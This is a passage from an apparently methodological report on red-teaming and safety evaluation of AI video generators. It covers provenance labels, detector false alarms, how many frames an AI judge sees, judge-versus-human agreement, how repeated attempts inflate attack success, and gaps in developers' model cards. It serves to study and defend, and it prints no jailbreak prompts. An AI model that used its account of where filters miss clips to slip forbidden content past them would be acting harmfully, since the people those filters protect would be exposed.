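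A published correction does not always solve the problem either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the subject. A team can ask a model about the same clip on the day it appears and again a week later, to check whether the model recognises the fake itself or only finds someone else's verdict.

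### Whether social platforms keep and show the labels

Most people will see the clip on a social platform and never have the original file. A label can fail there if the platform discards the Content Credentials when it processes the upload, or if it keeps them but shows the viewer nothing.

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real footage, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it. One video isn't enough to estimate each platform's failure rate, but the test showed that viewers often weren't told a video was fake even when the generator had signed the file correctly.

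The online publication Indicator ran a larger audit that year. It posted AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms and found correct labels on only about 30% of 516 posts. Both audits are more than a year old, and platforms can change their labels at any time. A developer should therefore repeat the test with its own clips before relying on platform labels as a safeguard.

Checking tools run by the platforms' owners also have flaws. Novak cites a July 2026 Reuters investigation, which found that Meta's detector missed some cropped images made with Meta's own AI tools. People often crop pictures before posting them, so a test on untouched files would not have revealed this fault.

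### How well people and detectors do

People are poor at recognising fakes, and newer generators have made it harder. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Das found that US adults' accuracy was roughly 71% on pictures made by early versions of the generator Midjourney and fell to 54% on pictures from models that came out in 2025 or later. These were still images, and video offers more clues because movement and sound can go wrong.

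In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and estimated that people distinguish real from fake video with 57% accuracy. The confidence interval ran from 48% to 67%, so people may have done no better than guessing. Many of the studies used older face swaps, and today's wholly generated scenes could be easier or harder to spot.

Older people may be at greater risk. AARP's *Why AI Slop Is Dangerous* describes a study of nearly 3,200 older adults by an Australian home care provider. Scores for recognising fakes fell with age and were only moderately better than chance. The study is weak evidence about video because it combined text, photos, audio and video, and didn't come from a research institute.

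Practice and attention seem to help people spot fakes. *Video Reality Test* (2025) used close-up clips in which people handle objects to make soft, relaxing sounds, and picture and sound have to match closely. Human experts got 81% right on clips from the most convincing generator, a version of Google's Veo 3.1, while the best AI model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 56%. Both the generator and the model are now out of date, and someone scrolling through a feed will pay less attention than an expert in a test.

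Specialised detectors often do well on material their makers chose and much worse on other material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that circulated on social media and other websites in 2024. Open-source video detectors scored about 50% lower on them than on earlier test sets. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip. Guessing scores 0.5, so a 50% drop would reduce a nearly perfect detector to chance.

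#### Why most alarms can be false

When fakes are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real clips. It will flag 90 fakes and 198 real clips, so about 69% of the flagged clips will be real.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
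| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags are right, or about 31%. If *b* is the share of clips that are fake, *h* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *a* the share of real clips it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

Catching every fake would raise the share of flags that are right to only about 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 82%, so the false alarm rate matters more for a platform that checks everything. For a fact-checker who receives mostly suspicious clips, about 98% of the same detector's flags are right if half the clips are fake.

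A false alarm on genuine footage of police violence or a flood can lead people to ignore a real event, and it gives anyone embarrassed by the footage an excuse to call it fake. A platform with a detector like this one could send flagged clips to a human reviewer instead of labelling them automatically.

### Following clips out of the product

A team testing provenance marks has to handle the clips as ordinary users would. It starts with harmless scenes, such as a dog crossing a garden, because the marks shouldn't depend on the subject and nobody will mistake the clips for news.

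1. Generate clips through every product and type of account. Download each in every way users can, since a free app and a paid API may add different marks.
2. Collect real recordings of similar scenes, with similar lengths and picture quality, from several kinds of phone and camera. Include some real footage with a small AI edit, and score it separately.
3. Check every signal on the original files. A mark that is missing here is a fault in the generator or the export, and no platform is to blame.
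4. Make separate copies by compressing, cropping, re-uploading and screen-recording the originals. Give the real recordings exactly the same treatment.
5. Check every signal again after each step. Then put some clips through several steps in a row, because a clip that spreads widely has usually been through more than one.
6. On each platform, record whether the downloaded file still contains its Content Credentials, whether a label appears, and how many taps it takes to find. Repeat this on a phone, on a computer and after someone shares the post.

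Private test posts are safer, but a platform may label public posts differently. The team can post a few harmless clips publicly, say in the caption that they are tests, and delete them afterwards. Clips of invented disasters should stay off the platforms, since someone could copy them before the team deletes them.

The table gives invented results for 100 generated clips and 1,000 real ones. The team divided the re-uploads among three platforms, one of which kept the Content Credentials.

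| Version | Logo readable | Valid credentials | Watermark found | Detector flags generated clips (of 100) | Detector flags real clips (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 99 | 91 | 20 |
| Compressed | 100 | 0 | 97 | 84 | 31 |
| Cropped | 62 | 0 | 94 | 88 | 22 |
| Re-uploaded | 100 | 33 | 96 | 80 | 38 |
| Screen recording | 97 | 0 | 78 | 59 | 74 |

The credentials disappeared in most copies, while the watermark usually survived. The detector caught fewer generated clips and flagged more real ones in the copies than in the originals. Testing only the originals would have made all four signals look reliable. If the team had compressed only the generated clips, it would have missed the increase in flagged real clips, and the detector might have looked better than it was by reacting to the compression.

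At the rate for screen recordings, the platform in the earlier example would get 59 correct flags and about 733 wrong ones, so only about 7% would be right. A detector could therefore be nearly useless on clips people have passed around, even if it works on the original files.

The watermark checker needs the same test on real footage. If it flags none of the 1,000 real clips, it could still raise false alarms on others. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is then 3 divided by the number of clips, here 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 real clips with no false alarms.

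The team should also give some of the files to volunteers and ask them to find out where the clips came from, using any tools they like. Volunteers may not know that a checker exists, and Google's requires them to log in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account. If the watermark survives in 96 re-uploaded clips but volunteers discover the origin of only 15, a stronger watermark won't help much. The developer would do more good by persuading platforms to check for the watermark and show the result.

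### What the labelling laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic video, images, sound and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and, after an extension under the EU's Digital Omnibus, on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.

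Since 2 August, Article 50 has also required people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a lighter form of disclosure. The rule doesn't cover someone who makes a fake flood clip for private, non-professional reasons, although the generator still has to mark the file. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

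California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and sound but not text, so a text-only chatbot doesn't have to label its output under the Act. Companies must put a hidden disclosure in their systems' output, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free public tool that detects their own material. Because the visible mark is optional, the Act allows changes like Gemini's.

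Norden's main criticism is that the hidden disclosure doesn't have to be readable by other companies' tools. A viewer might therefore have to try one checker after another on a clip, and still wouldn't know whether it was fake if none of them found a mark.

From 1 January 2027, California will require large online platforms to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show users what they find. It will also bar them from knowingly stripping that data from uploads. Article 50 has no matching duty for platforms that only host other people's clips. A developer could run the re-upload test in December and again in January to see how many platforms have changed. They could also repeat it from a European account, in case platforms apply the new rules only to Californians.

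## Judging the clips and counting the failures

The tests in the earlier sections all end with a count of forbidden clips. The same generator can have a failure rate of 4% or 64%, depending on how many tries the testers allow. The rate also depends on which frames the judge receives, how often the judge is wrong, and how well the model can draw the scene. Chatbot tests share most of these problems, but a judge of text normally gets the whole answer, while a judge of video often gets only some of the frames.

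### How many frames the judge needs

If a judge receives *r* evenly spaced frames per second, and an event lasts *d* seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame falls within the event is

min(1, *d* × *r*).

At one frame per second, the judge has a 25% chance of seeing an event that lasts a quarter of a second. At four frames per second, it always gets one frame of the event. But a single frame can't show harm that appears only across a sequence of frames, and the judge needs eight frames per second to always get two.

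Taking a fixed number of frames from each clip works less well as clips get longer. Potter and colleagues took ten frames from clips that lasted less than ten seconds. Several current products can make 30-second clips, and ten frames from one of those would be one every three seconds. The judge would then get a frame of a quarter-second event only about 8% of the time.

For T2VSafetyBench, Miao and colleagues sampled one frame per second. They argued that the models of 2024 changed the picture only gradually, and that GPT-4's ratings mostly agreed with those of people who had watched the full videos. That was reasonable for those models, since three of the four main generators made clips of three or four seconds in which little happened. But agreement on slow clips doesn't show that the method works on fast ones, and a current model can fit a convincing fight into a few seconds. Anyone reusing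 the benchmark should check whether one frame per second is still enough.

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models about brief events in 1,000 videos, such as an object falling or a ball changing direction. They timed 609 of these events, and 87.7% lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five. It did no better at 8 or 16. The open model Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 24.1% at one frame per second to 25.7% at 16.

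More frames don't solve the whole problem, because a model can receive the right frames and still misread them. On a sample of 300 questions, people found that the frames sent to the open models at eight per second usually contained enough to answer, yet the models got only 21% to 32% of those questions right. People watching the videos scored about 84%. Choosing frames that seemed relevant to the question didn't help either. One such method covered 567 of the 609 events, fewer than the 582 covered by evenly spaced frames. These questions were hard by design and had nothing to do with safety, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. A current judge may therefore do much better, but a team has to measure its accuracy to know.

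In studies of video quality, sampling more frames per second made little difference. *RoboJudge* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's ratings of generated robot videos with people's ratings, and the correlation stayed at 0.62 whether the model received two, four or eight frames per second. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) also found that scores hardly changed between those rates. These results may not apply to violations, because a violation can last only a few frames, while poor quality often lasts for much of a clip.

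*Time Blindness* (2025) tested an extreme case, using clips whose content is visible only in motion. Three people identified about 95% of the content at 20 or 30 frames per second, 13% at five and none at one. Four video models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every rate. This shows that some content can disappear completely at the frame rates judges normally use, though ordinary clips are nothing like these.

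Showing the judge four frames per second is a sensible starting point. To test this rate, a team can insert a red card for a quarter of a second into each of 100 harmless clips and ask the judge whether a card appears. The team can also run the judge twice on a sample of real test clips, doubling the frame rate the second time, and have people watch every clip whose verdict changed.

### Checking the judge against people

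Miao and colleagues had 60 volunteers watch and rate full clips, with at least three volunteers for each clip and a second round of cross-checking. They then calculated the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the volunteers', where 1 is perfect correlation. It was above 0.8 for eight of the 12 kinds of harm. The correlation was highest for temporal risk, at 0.889, and lowest for disturbing content, at 0.602, perhaps because GPT-4 didn't recognise what people find frightening in clips without blood.

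The 0.889 is probably less impressive than it looks. Most of Pika's clips in that category were unsafe, and nearly all of the other generators' clips were safe. If the coefficient pools all four generators, as it seems to, a judge could score well largely by telling Pika's clips apart from the rest.

For disturbing content, the choice of judge changed which model looked worse. GPT-4 rated 73.4% of Pika's clips and 93.0% of Open-Sora's unsafe, while the volunteers rated 97.8% and 83.2% unsafe. The ranking also changed for political sensitivity. GPT-4 rated Stable Video Diffusion worst, but the volunteers rated 49.6% of its clips unsafe, compared with 67.2% of Gen-2's.

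#### Why high agreement can hide a wrong rate

*Reading Scene States* (2026) includes a small comparison in which three people and GPT-4o-mini each judged whether 50 text answers counted as successful attacks. The model agreed with the human majority on 92% of the answers, but it counted 72% as successes, while the majority counted 80%. That is four disagreements and four fewer successes, so in every disagreement the model missed a success that the majority had found.

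Raw agreement is also partly luck. Two judges who label 80% and 72% of the answers successful at random would agree 63.2% of the time, since 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.632. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.92 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) ≈ 0.78,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The correction matters more when violations are rare. If 8% of a product's clips are harmful, a useless judge that calls every clip safe agrees with people 92% of the time.

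Potter and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators on 86% of clips. That level of agreement supports their finding of a large gap between the best commercial product and the open models, but it is much weaker support for ranking two open models whose rates differ by a percentage point or two.

A team should measure missed violations and false alarms separately, which doesn't require people to watch every clip. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 2,000 clips. People watch all 200 and confirm 150 violations. They also watch a random 200 of the 1,800 clips that passed and find four violations, or 2%, which suggests about 36 among all 1,800. The estimated total is 186 violations, or 9.3% of the 2,000 clips.

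The judge's figure of 10% was close only because its 50 false alarms roughly cancelled its misses. Checking only the flagged clips would have given 7.5%. The estimate of 36 missed clips is rough, since four violations in 200 clips could mean anything from about 10 to 90 misses. If that range is too wide for the decision, people need to watch more of the clips that passed.

#### Making an automated judge more reliable

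A judge that returns only "unsafe" is hard to check. *Anti-Prompt* (2026), a study of ways to stop image-to-video tools from altering people's pictures, required the judge to list what it observed, with frame numbers, before giving any score. If the judge lists a knife in frame 23, a reviewer can check that frame.

The number of failures also depends on the threshold for calling a clip unsafe. GPT-4 rated each T2VSafetyBench clip from 0% to 100%, and Miao and colleagues counted anything above 50% as unsafe. On their scale, 60% meant that the clip partly met the definition but was ambiguous, so a slightly higher threshold would have counted many borderline clips as safe. In *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead set the threshold to match human decisions and took the judge's confidence into account. Their benchmark tests models that answer questions about videos, but the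 same approach would work for generated clips.

Training a judge on human ratings can help more than choosing a bigger model. *RoboJudge* trained a small open model this way and raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.72, above GPT-5.5's 0.62. A red team with a few thousand labelled clips could try the same, as long as it validates the judge on clips it didn't use for training.

Teams should also run the judge more than once on the same clips. *KeyFrame-Compass* ran its judge five times and found that the average scores were stable. But individual verdicts can change while the average stays the same, so a team deciding whether a particular clip breaks a rule should look at the individual verdicts. The team has to repeat the human check whenever the supplier updates the judge.

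### Looking after reviewers, and what their disagreements mean

Even with automated judging, people still have to watch unpleasant clips. Realistic footage of an injury, with sound, is probably harder on a reviewer than a written description of it. Besides giving the warnings described earlier, Miao and colleagues accepted only healthy adults, excluded people with heart disease or a tendency to faint, and gave everyone a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of viewing.

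Proper breaks add a lot of time to a review. If three people each watch 1,560 clips at 30 seconds per clip, the viewing takes 39 hours in total, and breaks equal to half the viewing time raise that to 58.5 hours. A team can reduce reviewers' exposure by showing small, blurred or black-and-white stills first and playing the full clip only if the stills don't settle the question. But shrinking or blurring an image can hide detail, black and white can hide blood, and stills can't show sound or movement, so a reviewer shouldn't pass a clip based on softened material alone.

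Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Reading Scene States*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 90% to 94% of the same 50 answers, and the attack success rate ranged from 76% to 82% depending on who judged the answers. Video leaves more to interpret than the written answers in that study.

Some disagreement comes from culture. A hand gesture may be an insult in one country and mean nothing in another, and people differ about how much bare skin makes a dance sexual. Miao and colleagues' volunteers were mostly students from several countries, with a balance of men and women. The researchers gave them definitions and examples, which makes the ratings more consistent. But students are still a narrow group, and their idea of "disturbing" may not match that of, for example, an older woman in Jakarta.

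A majority vote hides disagreements between reviewers. If two reviewers pass a clip and the third recognises a slur in her own language, the vote wrongly passes the clip. Teams should keep the individual ratings and read the comments on split decisions. A second viewing may settle the matter if reviewers saw different things, but if they saw the same thing and interpreted the rule differently, the rule needs rewriting. A single worldwide failure rate also doesn't mean much if the product follows different rules in different countries.

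### Why the number of attempts changes everything

If 4% of independent attempts get through, the chance of at least one success in 25 is

1 − 0.96^25 ≈ 64%.

The share of goals that succeeded at least once was 18% after five attempts and 98% after 100, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. T2VSafetyBench generated four clips for each prompt but reported the share of all clips that were unsafe, so its figures can't be compared directly with rates that count a goal as a success if any attempt works.

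Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Before comparing two rates, they ask whether both measure the same thing, which requires the tests to have the same goals, definition of success and attack conditions. Error bars don't correct for a mismatch in any of these. The judge then has to measure success well enough in both tests.

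#### When attempts aren't independent

The 64% figure assumes that every goal has the same 4% chance of success on every attempt, but in practice the chance differs between goals. In the invented cases below, the average success rate for a single attempt is always 4%.

| How the goals differ | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 4% of the time | 4% | 64% |
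| One goal in five succeeds 20% of the time, the others never | 4% | 20% |
| Four goals in 100 always succeed, the others never | 4% | 4% |

For fixed prompts with fresh noise on each run, the 64% is an upper limit, because any variation between goals lowers it. A prompt filter that always gives the same answer can create that variation, since new noise won't help a request the filter blocks before it reaches the model. Repeating a run with the same noise setting may produce the same clip.

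Chouldechova and colleagues measured this by testing a text model on 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate for one attempt barely changed, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. Two systems that look equally safe on one attempt can therefore look very different after 25. The solution is to run all 25 attempts and count the successes instead of extrapolating from one.

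People who learn from each refusal can exceed the ceiling because their attempts improve. Account suspension has the opposite effect. If the product closes an account after ten blocked requests, an ordinary abuser needs a new account for attempts 11 to 25. A tester whose research account is protected from suspension would therefore overestimate what that abuser could do.

#### Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes

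A judge with a false alarm rate of 2% sounds excellent. But if the generator never produces a forbidden clip and the team makes 25 attempts at each goal, the chance of at least one false alarm per goal is

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%,

assuming the errors are independent. A perfectly safe product would have an attack success rate of about 40%. The problem is worse when the judge also steers the search, as in TEAR. People should therefore confirm at least one clip for every goal that the team counts as a success. With 50 goals, that is at most 50 confirmed clips, a small job compared with watching all 1,250.

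### What no failures in 39 tests can show

A team that sees no failures in 39 tests may be tempted to report a failure rate of zero. The true rate could be quite a bit higher. If it is *p*, the chance of 39 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^39. The 95% upper bound, for which the previous section used a rule of thumb, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^39 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 7.4%.

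A product that failed on one request in 14 would pass such a test about 5% of the time. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure.

Even a large benchmark can have few tests in each category. Potter and colleagues wrote 390 direct harmful requests covering 13 kinds of harm, an average of 30 for each. If a model has no failures on 30 requests, the upper bound on its true failure rate is still 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

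Four clips for each of 39 prompts make 156 clips, and a bound calculated from 156 would be only 1.9%. That bound is fair for estimating how often those particular prompts fail, provided their failure rates are similar. It's too optimistic for new prompts, because the team learns much less from four clips of the same scene than from clips of four different scenes. The bound for new prompts is somewhere between 1.9% and 7.4%, so reporting 7.4% is safer.

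A drop in failures can also be due to chance. Failures might fall from six in 39 to three in 39 after an engineer changes a filter, but even if the change had no effect, a difference at least that large in one direction or the other would appear nearly half the time. Running the same prompts before and after the change and checking which ones had different results makes the comparison more sensitive.

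### Weak models that look safe

A video generator that can't draw two people struggling produces a harmless blur, which the judge counts as a pass, whereas a chatbot that writes clumsily can still give away a dangerous fact. Miao and colleagues tested seven generators besides their four main ones. Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest average unsafe rate of the seven, 21%, and GPT-4 found no temporal risk in its clips. The researchers attributed this to its limited ability. Vidu, which was much better at continuous action, had a temporal risk rate of 80%.

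Limited ability doesn't explain every low harm score. Potter and colleagues' results can help separate ability from safety, because they tested the same generators for both, measuring ability by how accurately they drew what harmless but tricky prompts described. The harm figures here average the results for direct and reworded requests.

| Generator | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Harmful clips |
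|---|---|---|
| Luma | 68% | 17% |
| Pika | 63% | 40% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 49% | 33% |
| Nova Reel | 46% | 10% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 38% | 36% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 37% | 33% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 36% | 24% |

Luma followed instructions best and had the second-lowest harm rate, so something other than inability kept the rate low, probably its filters. VideoCrafter2 never refused a request and was the least accurate of the seven models, so its 24% harm rate probably reflects poor ability. Nova Reel's rate is harder to interpret because the model refused many requests but was also not very good at generating what people asked for.

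This is only a rough comparison, because the harmless prompts in that study were about different things from the harmful ones. A better test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that is equally hard to generate. For example, a fight between two people in a crowded bar could be paired with two people dancing in the same bar, with as much contact, movement and camera work. The matched prompts used to test filters served a different purpose and had to be worded alike.

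Here are invented results for 100 pairs.

| Model | Harmless scenes drawn correctly | Forbidden scenes drawn | Forbidden as a share of harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Newer | 90 | 27 | 30% |

The newer model produces more forbidden clips (27, up from 15), and users will meet more of them. But its safeguards have improved, because it produces a smaller share of the forbidden clips it could probably draw (30%, down from 50%). A team needs to report both the counts and the percentages to show the extra harm as well as the improvement.

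Over-blocking can distort the comparison by making the model look less able than it is, for example if a filter rejects half the dancing scenes. A developer should therefore run the harmless requests with the filters off. Outside testers can't do that, so they should list blocked requests separately. The count of forbidden scenes may also be low because the developer removed violent footage from the training data, which is a real safeguard and rightly counts as one in the comparison.

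### What a test costs

A modest test might use 390 prompts and make four 10-second clips from each, for a total of 15,600 seconds of video. Google charges $0.07 a second for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so the clips would cost $1,092. If the team refines every prompt over eight rounds, the total would be $8,736.

The same test is far cheaper on a chatbot. In October, Google charged $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for its text model Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 100 tokens per prompt and 1,000 per answer, including the model's reasoning, 1,560 answers cost about $6, and eight rounds cost about $48. A chatbot tester could make more than 700 attempts per prompt for the price of four video attempts.

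At $25 an hour, the 58.5 hours of human review described above would cost about $1,460, more than generating the clips. Automated judges reduce that cost, which is one reason teams are tempted to skip the human check.

A large company could easily afford these sums, but they limit what a university group or a charity tests. The easiest way to save money is to make only one attempt at each goal, as *Multi2AV-Safety* did with Seedance 2.0. This represents a casual user fairly well, but not someone who keeps trying. Groups can also test small open models on their own computers, but that teaches them little about the products most people use. They may also leave out other languages, longer clips and edits over several turns, where some of the less familiar failures are likely to occur.

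Lowering the resolution is a better way to save money. TrustList gives Google's price at 360p as $0.023 a second, which would reduce the cost of the test to about $359. Small text and distant faces may be unreadable at that size, and the product's filters might behave differently, so the team should repeat part of the test at the resolution customers use. The team can also save most of its attempts for the most serious goals, as in the earlier scope. If it records which attempt first succeeded for each goal, readers can work out the attack success rate for any smaller number of attempts.

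### What a report has to state

A reader needs the following to interpret a failure rate for a video generator:

- The product, model version, test date, country and type of account, and which filters were on.
- The rules that define a forbidden clip, and the number and source of the goals in each category.
- The number of attempts per goal, whether testers could change their approach after a refusal, and when they stopped.
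- Whether the rate counts goals with at least one success or individual clips.
- How many requests the filters blocked, how many failed for technical reasons, and how the team counted both.
- The length and resolution of the clips, how many frames per second the judge received, and whether it received the sound.
- The judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and whether it also guided the search for prompts.
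- How many clips people checked, how they chose them, and how many violations and false alarms they found.
- Who the reviewers were, how many watched each clip, and how often they disagreed.
- An upper bound or confidence interval for each category, based on separate goals instead of repeated clips.
- The model's success on harmless scenes of equal difficulty, and the share of harmless requests that the filters blocked.

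## What developers and outside testers have published

Published tests of video generators usually leave out much of that list. OpenAI reported how often Sora 2's filters missed forbidden clips, but not how many clips it tested. Google described its testing of Veo 3 and the first Gemini Omni Flash but gave no safety scores. Outside researchers often give more detail. They also report much higher failure rates, partly because they count different things.

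### What the developers' cards contain

OpenAI published a card for the first Sora in December 2024. Its Sora 2 card, published nine months later, refers readers to the first for a full account of its safeguards against CSAM. The table compares five later cards. Two, Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), cover versions of the same video system. ChatGPT Images 2.5 makes still pictures, but its filters work much like Sora 2's and its card is a year newer.

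| Card | Who tested | What they tested | Safety results | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (May 2025) | Internal and external specialists, and a group outside the development team | The model, with further checks on each product that uses it | Findings in words on bias, deepfakes and policy violations | Failure rates and the number of safety tests |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | OpenAI staff and outside testers | The output filters, on clips from a helpful-only model | Filters caught 95.10% to 99.70% of unsafe clips and passed 94.60% to 99.11% of harmless ones | The number of clips; results for the prompt filter, child safety, deception and provenance |
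| Veo 3.1 Lite (April 2026) | Google DeepMind | The model, compared with Veo 3.1 | No safety regression | All figures behind that statement |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Specialists outside the development team, and automated red teaming | Deliberate misuse and accidental failures | None | Failure rates and findings |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | OpenAI, with automated grading | The whole safety system, on adversarial prompts | Users would have received an unsafe image for 1.09% or 1.41% of prompts, depending on the model | The number of prompts in each category; over-blocking |

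Google revises its model cards after publication. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists updates to the Veo 3 card in January 2026 and the Gemini Omni Flash card in August. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash has a card dated 5 November. The table describes the original Veo 3 and Omni Flash cards, so the later versions are a better starting point for assessing the current products.

Google gave more detail about quality than about safety. Human raters compared Veo 3 with competing models on one set of 1,003 prompts and another of 527. For Veo 3.1 Lite, Google DeepMind reported a 54.6% win rate against Veo 3.1 Fast over 1,000 text prompts. It covered the same model's safety result in one sentence, reporting no regression compared with Veo 3.1. Readers can't conclude much from that without knowing how often Veo 3.1 fails, and a small test could have missed a regression.

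Google described some of what its testers found in Veo 3. The model tended to show people with lighter skin when a prompt didn't mention race. It could make deepfakes, but Google considered them lower in quality than those from dedicated tools. That comparison is from May 2025, and generators have improved a lot since then. Testers also found violations of Google's content policies. The company fixed "specific issues" before launch but didn't say which.

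Google DeepMind tested Gemini Omni Flash separately for deliberate misuse and for harm that follows an innocent request. The model's May 2026 card doesn't report the results of either test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published the same month for a chat model, does include automated safety scores, though only relative ones.

### How OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters

OpenAI's test had four steps:

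1. Red teamers supplied thousands of adversarial prompts, which OpenAI sorted by use and by policy area.
2. A helpful-only version of Sora 2 generated clips from them.
3. OpenAI graded the clips and turned the results into an automated test.
4. The production filters scanned the frames, captions and audio transcripts, and OpenAI counted what they blocked.

The table converts OpenAI's percentages into mistakes per 1,000 clips.

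| Category | Unsafe clips missed, per 1,000 | Harmless clips blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a likeness | 40 | 38 |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 49 | 30 |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 32 | 9 |

In the first row, the filters caught 96.04% of the unsafe clips and passed 96.20% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if a product generated 1,000 unsafe clips and 100,000 harmless ones in a day, the filters would miss about 40 unsafe clips and block 3,800 harmless ones. About four in five of the blocked clips would be harmless.

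This probably overstates how often the filter would block ordinary users' harmless videos. If the harmless test clips also came from the adversarial prompts, many resembled prohibited content, as a scene with people in swimwear might. A filter is much more likely to block those than a video of a dog.

The self-harm filter missed the fewest unsafe clips and blocked the most harmless ones, which is what a strict threshold would produce. The filters did better on both measures when a sexual clip used someone's likeness than when it didn't, which strictness can't explain. OpenAI applied extra classifiers to videos of real people, which may have helped, and the clips may also have been easier to classify.

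OpenAI averaged the results across different uses of the product, which can hide poor results for one use. Suppose a category contains 900 clips made from text and 100 made from uploaded pictures. If the filters catch 98% of the clips made from text and 70% of those made from pictures, the overall figure is 95.2%.

The gaps mentioned earlier, for fraud and the protection of minors, are a bigger problem. The table also omits wrongdoing, which outside testers tried to get the model to depict. OpenAI described classifiers meant to stop certain kinds of fraud but did not report how often they worked. It also listed three provenance tools, including an internal detector, but gave no figures for how well any of them worked after a video was copied or edited.

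The likeness row may also have gone out of date in March 2026, when OpenAI began to accept photographs of friends and family.

### What counts as a failure for ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI used the three outcomes mentioned earlier for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which has two models, Sunburst and Flare. The shares for Sunburst were 77.0% safe images, 21.9% blocked requests, and 1.09% unsafe images that would have reached the user.

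The 1.09% is a share of all prompts, including the 77% that led to harmless images, so it depends on how effective the prompts were. If OpenAI had added an equal number of prompts that always produced harmless images, the figure would have halved with no change in the filters.

Dividing the unsafe images by everything that was either blocked or unsafe gives something closer to a miss rate:

1.09 / (1.09 + 21.9) ≈ 4.7%.

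This assumes that every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image. If only half would have, the rate is about 9%. The table shows the same calculation for some categories.

| Category (Sunburst) | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe images as a share of blocked plus unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
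| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Wrongdoing looks only slightly worse than the other categories in OpenAI's own column, but much worse in the last one. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, of which the safeguards blocked 25 and missed 7. Because these counts are small, the 95% confidence interval around the 21.9% runs from about 9% to 40%. Wrongdoing is still the category that most needs a larger test.

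The 0.00% for extremism is also uncertain, because the test may have used few prompts. The smallest number that fits all the percentages in that category is 39, although 78 would fit too. With 39 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 7.4%, as the previous section calculated. The earlier version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, had a rate of 2.56%, which would be one failure in 39 prompts.

OpenAI ran the same prompts on the old and new versions and used a statistical test for matched results. None of the changes in unsafe images was statistically significant, including the overall drop from 1.64% to 1.09%. Flare's rate also fell, to 1.41%, but its combined share of blocked and unsafe results rose slightly, from 6.6% to 6.8%. Flare produced safe images more often than the old version, so the improvement may come from the model rather than the filters.

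OpenAI also used a chatbot test on its image generators, because a model that can draw legible text can answer a dangerous question in an image. It gave the models questions on biology and cybersecurity, had them draw their working and a final answer, and graded the final answer. Neither model reached the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability, but OpenAI still applied the stricter biological safeguards. The same test could be used on a video generator that renders text well.

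### What outsiders have measured

#### Seven video generators compared

The benchmark VMDT has appeared in several earlier sections for its safety results, but Potter and colleagues tested the seven generators on five dimensions.

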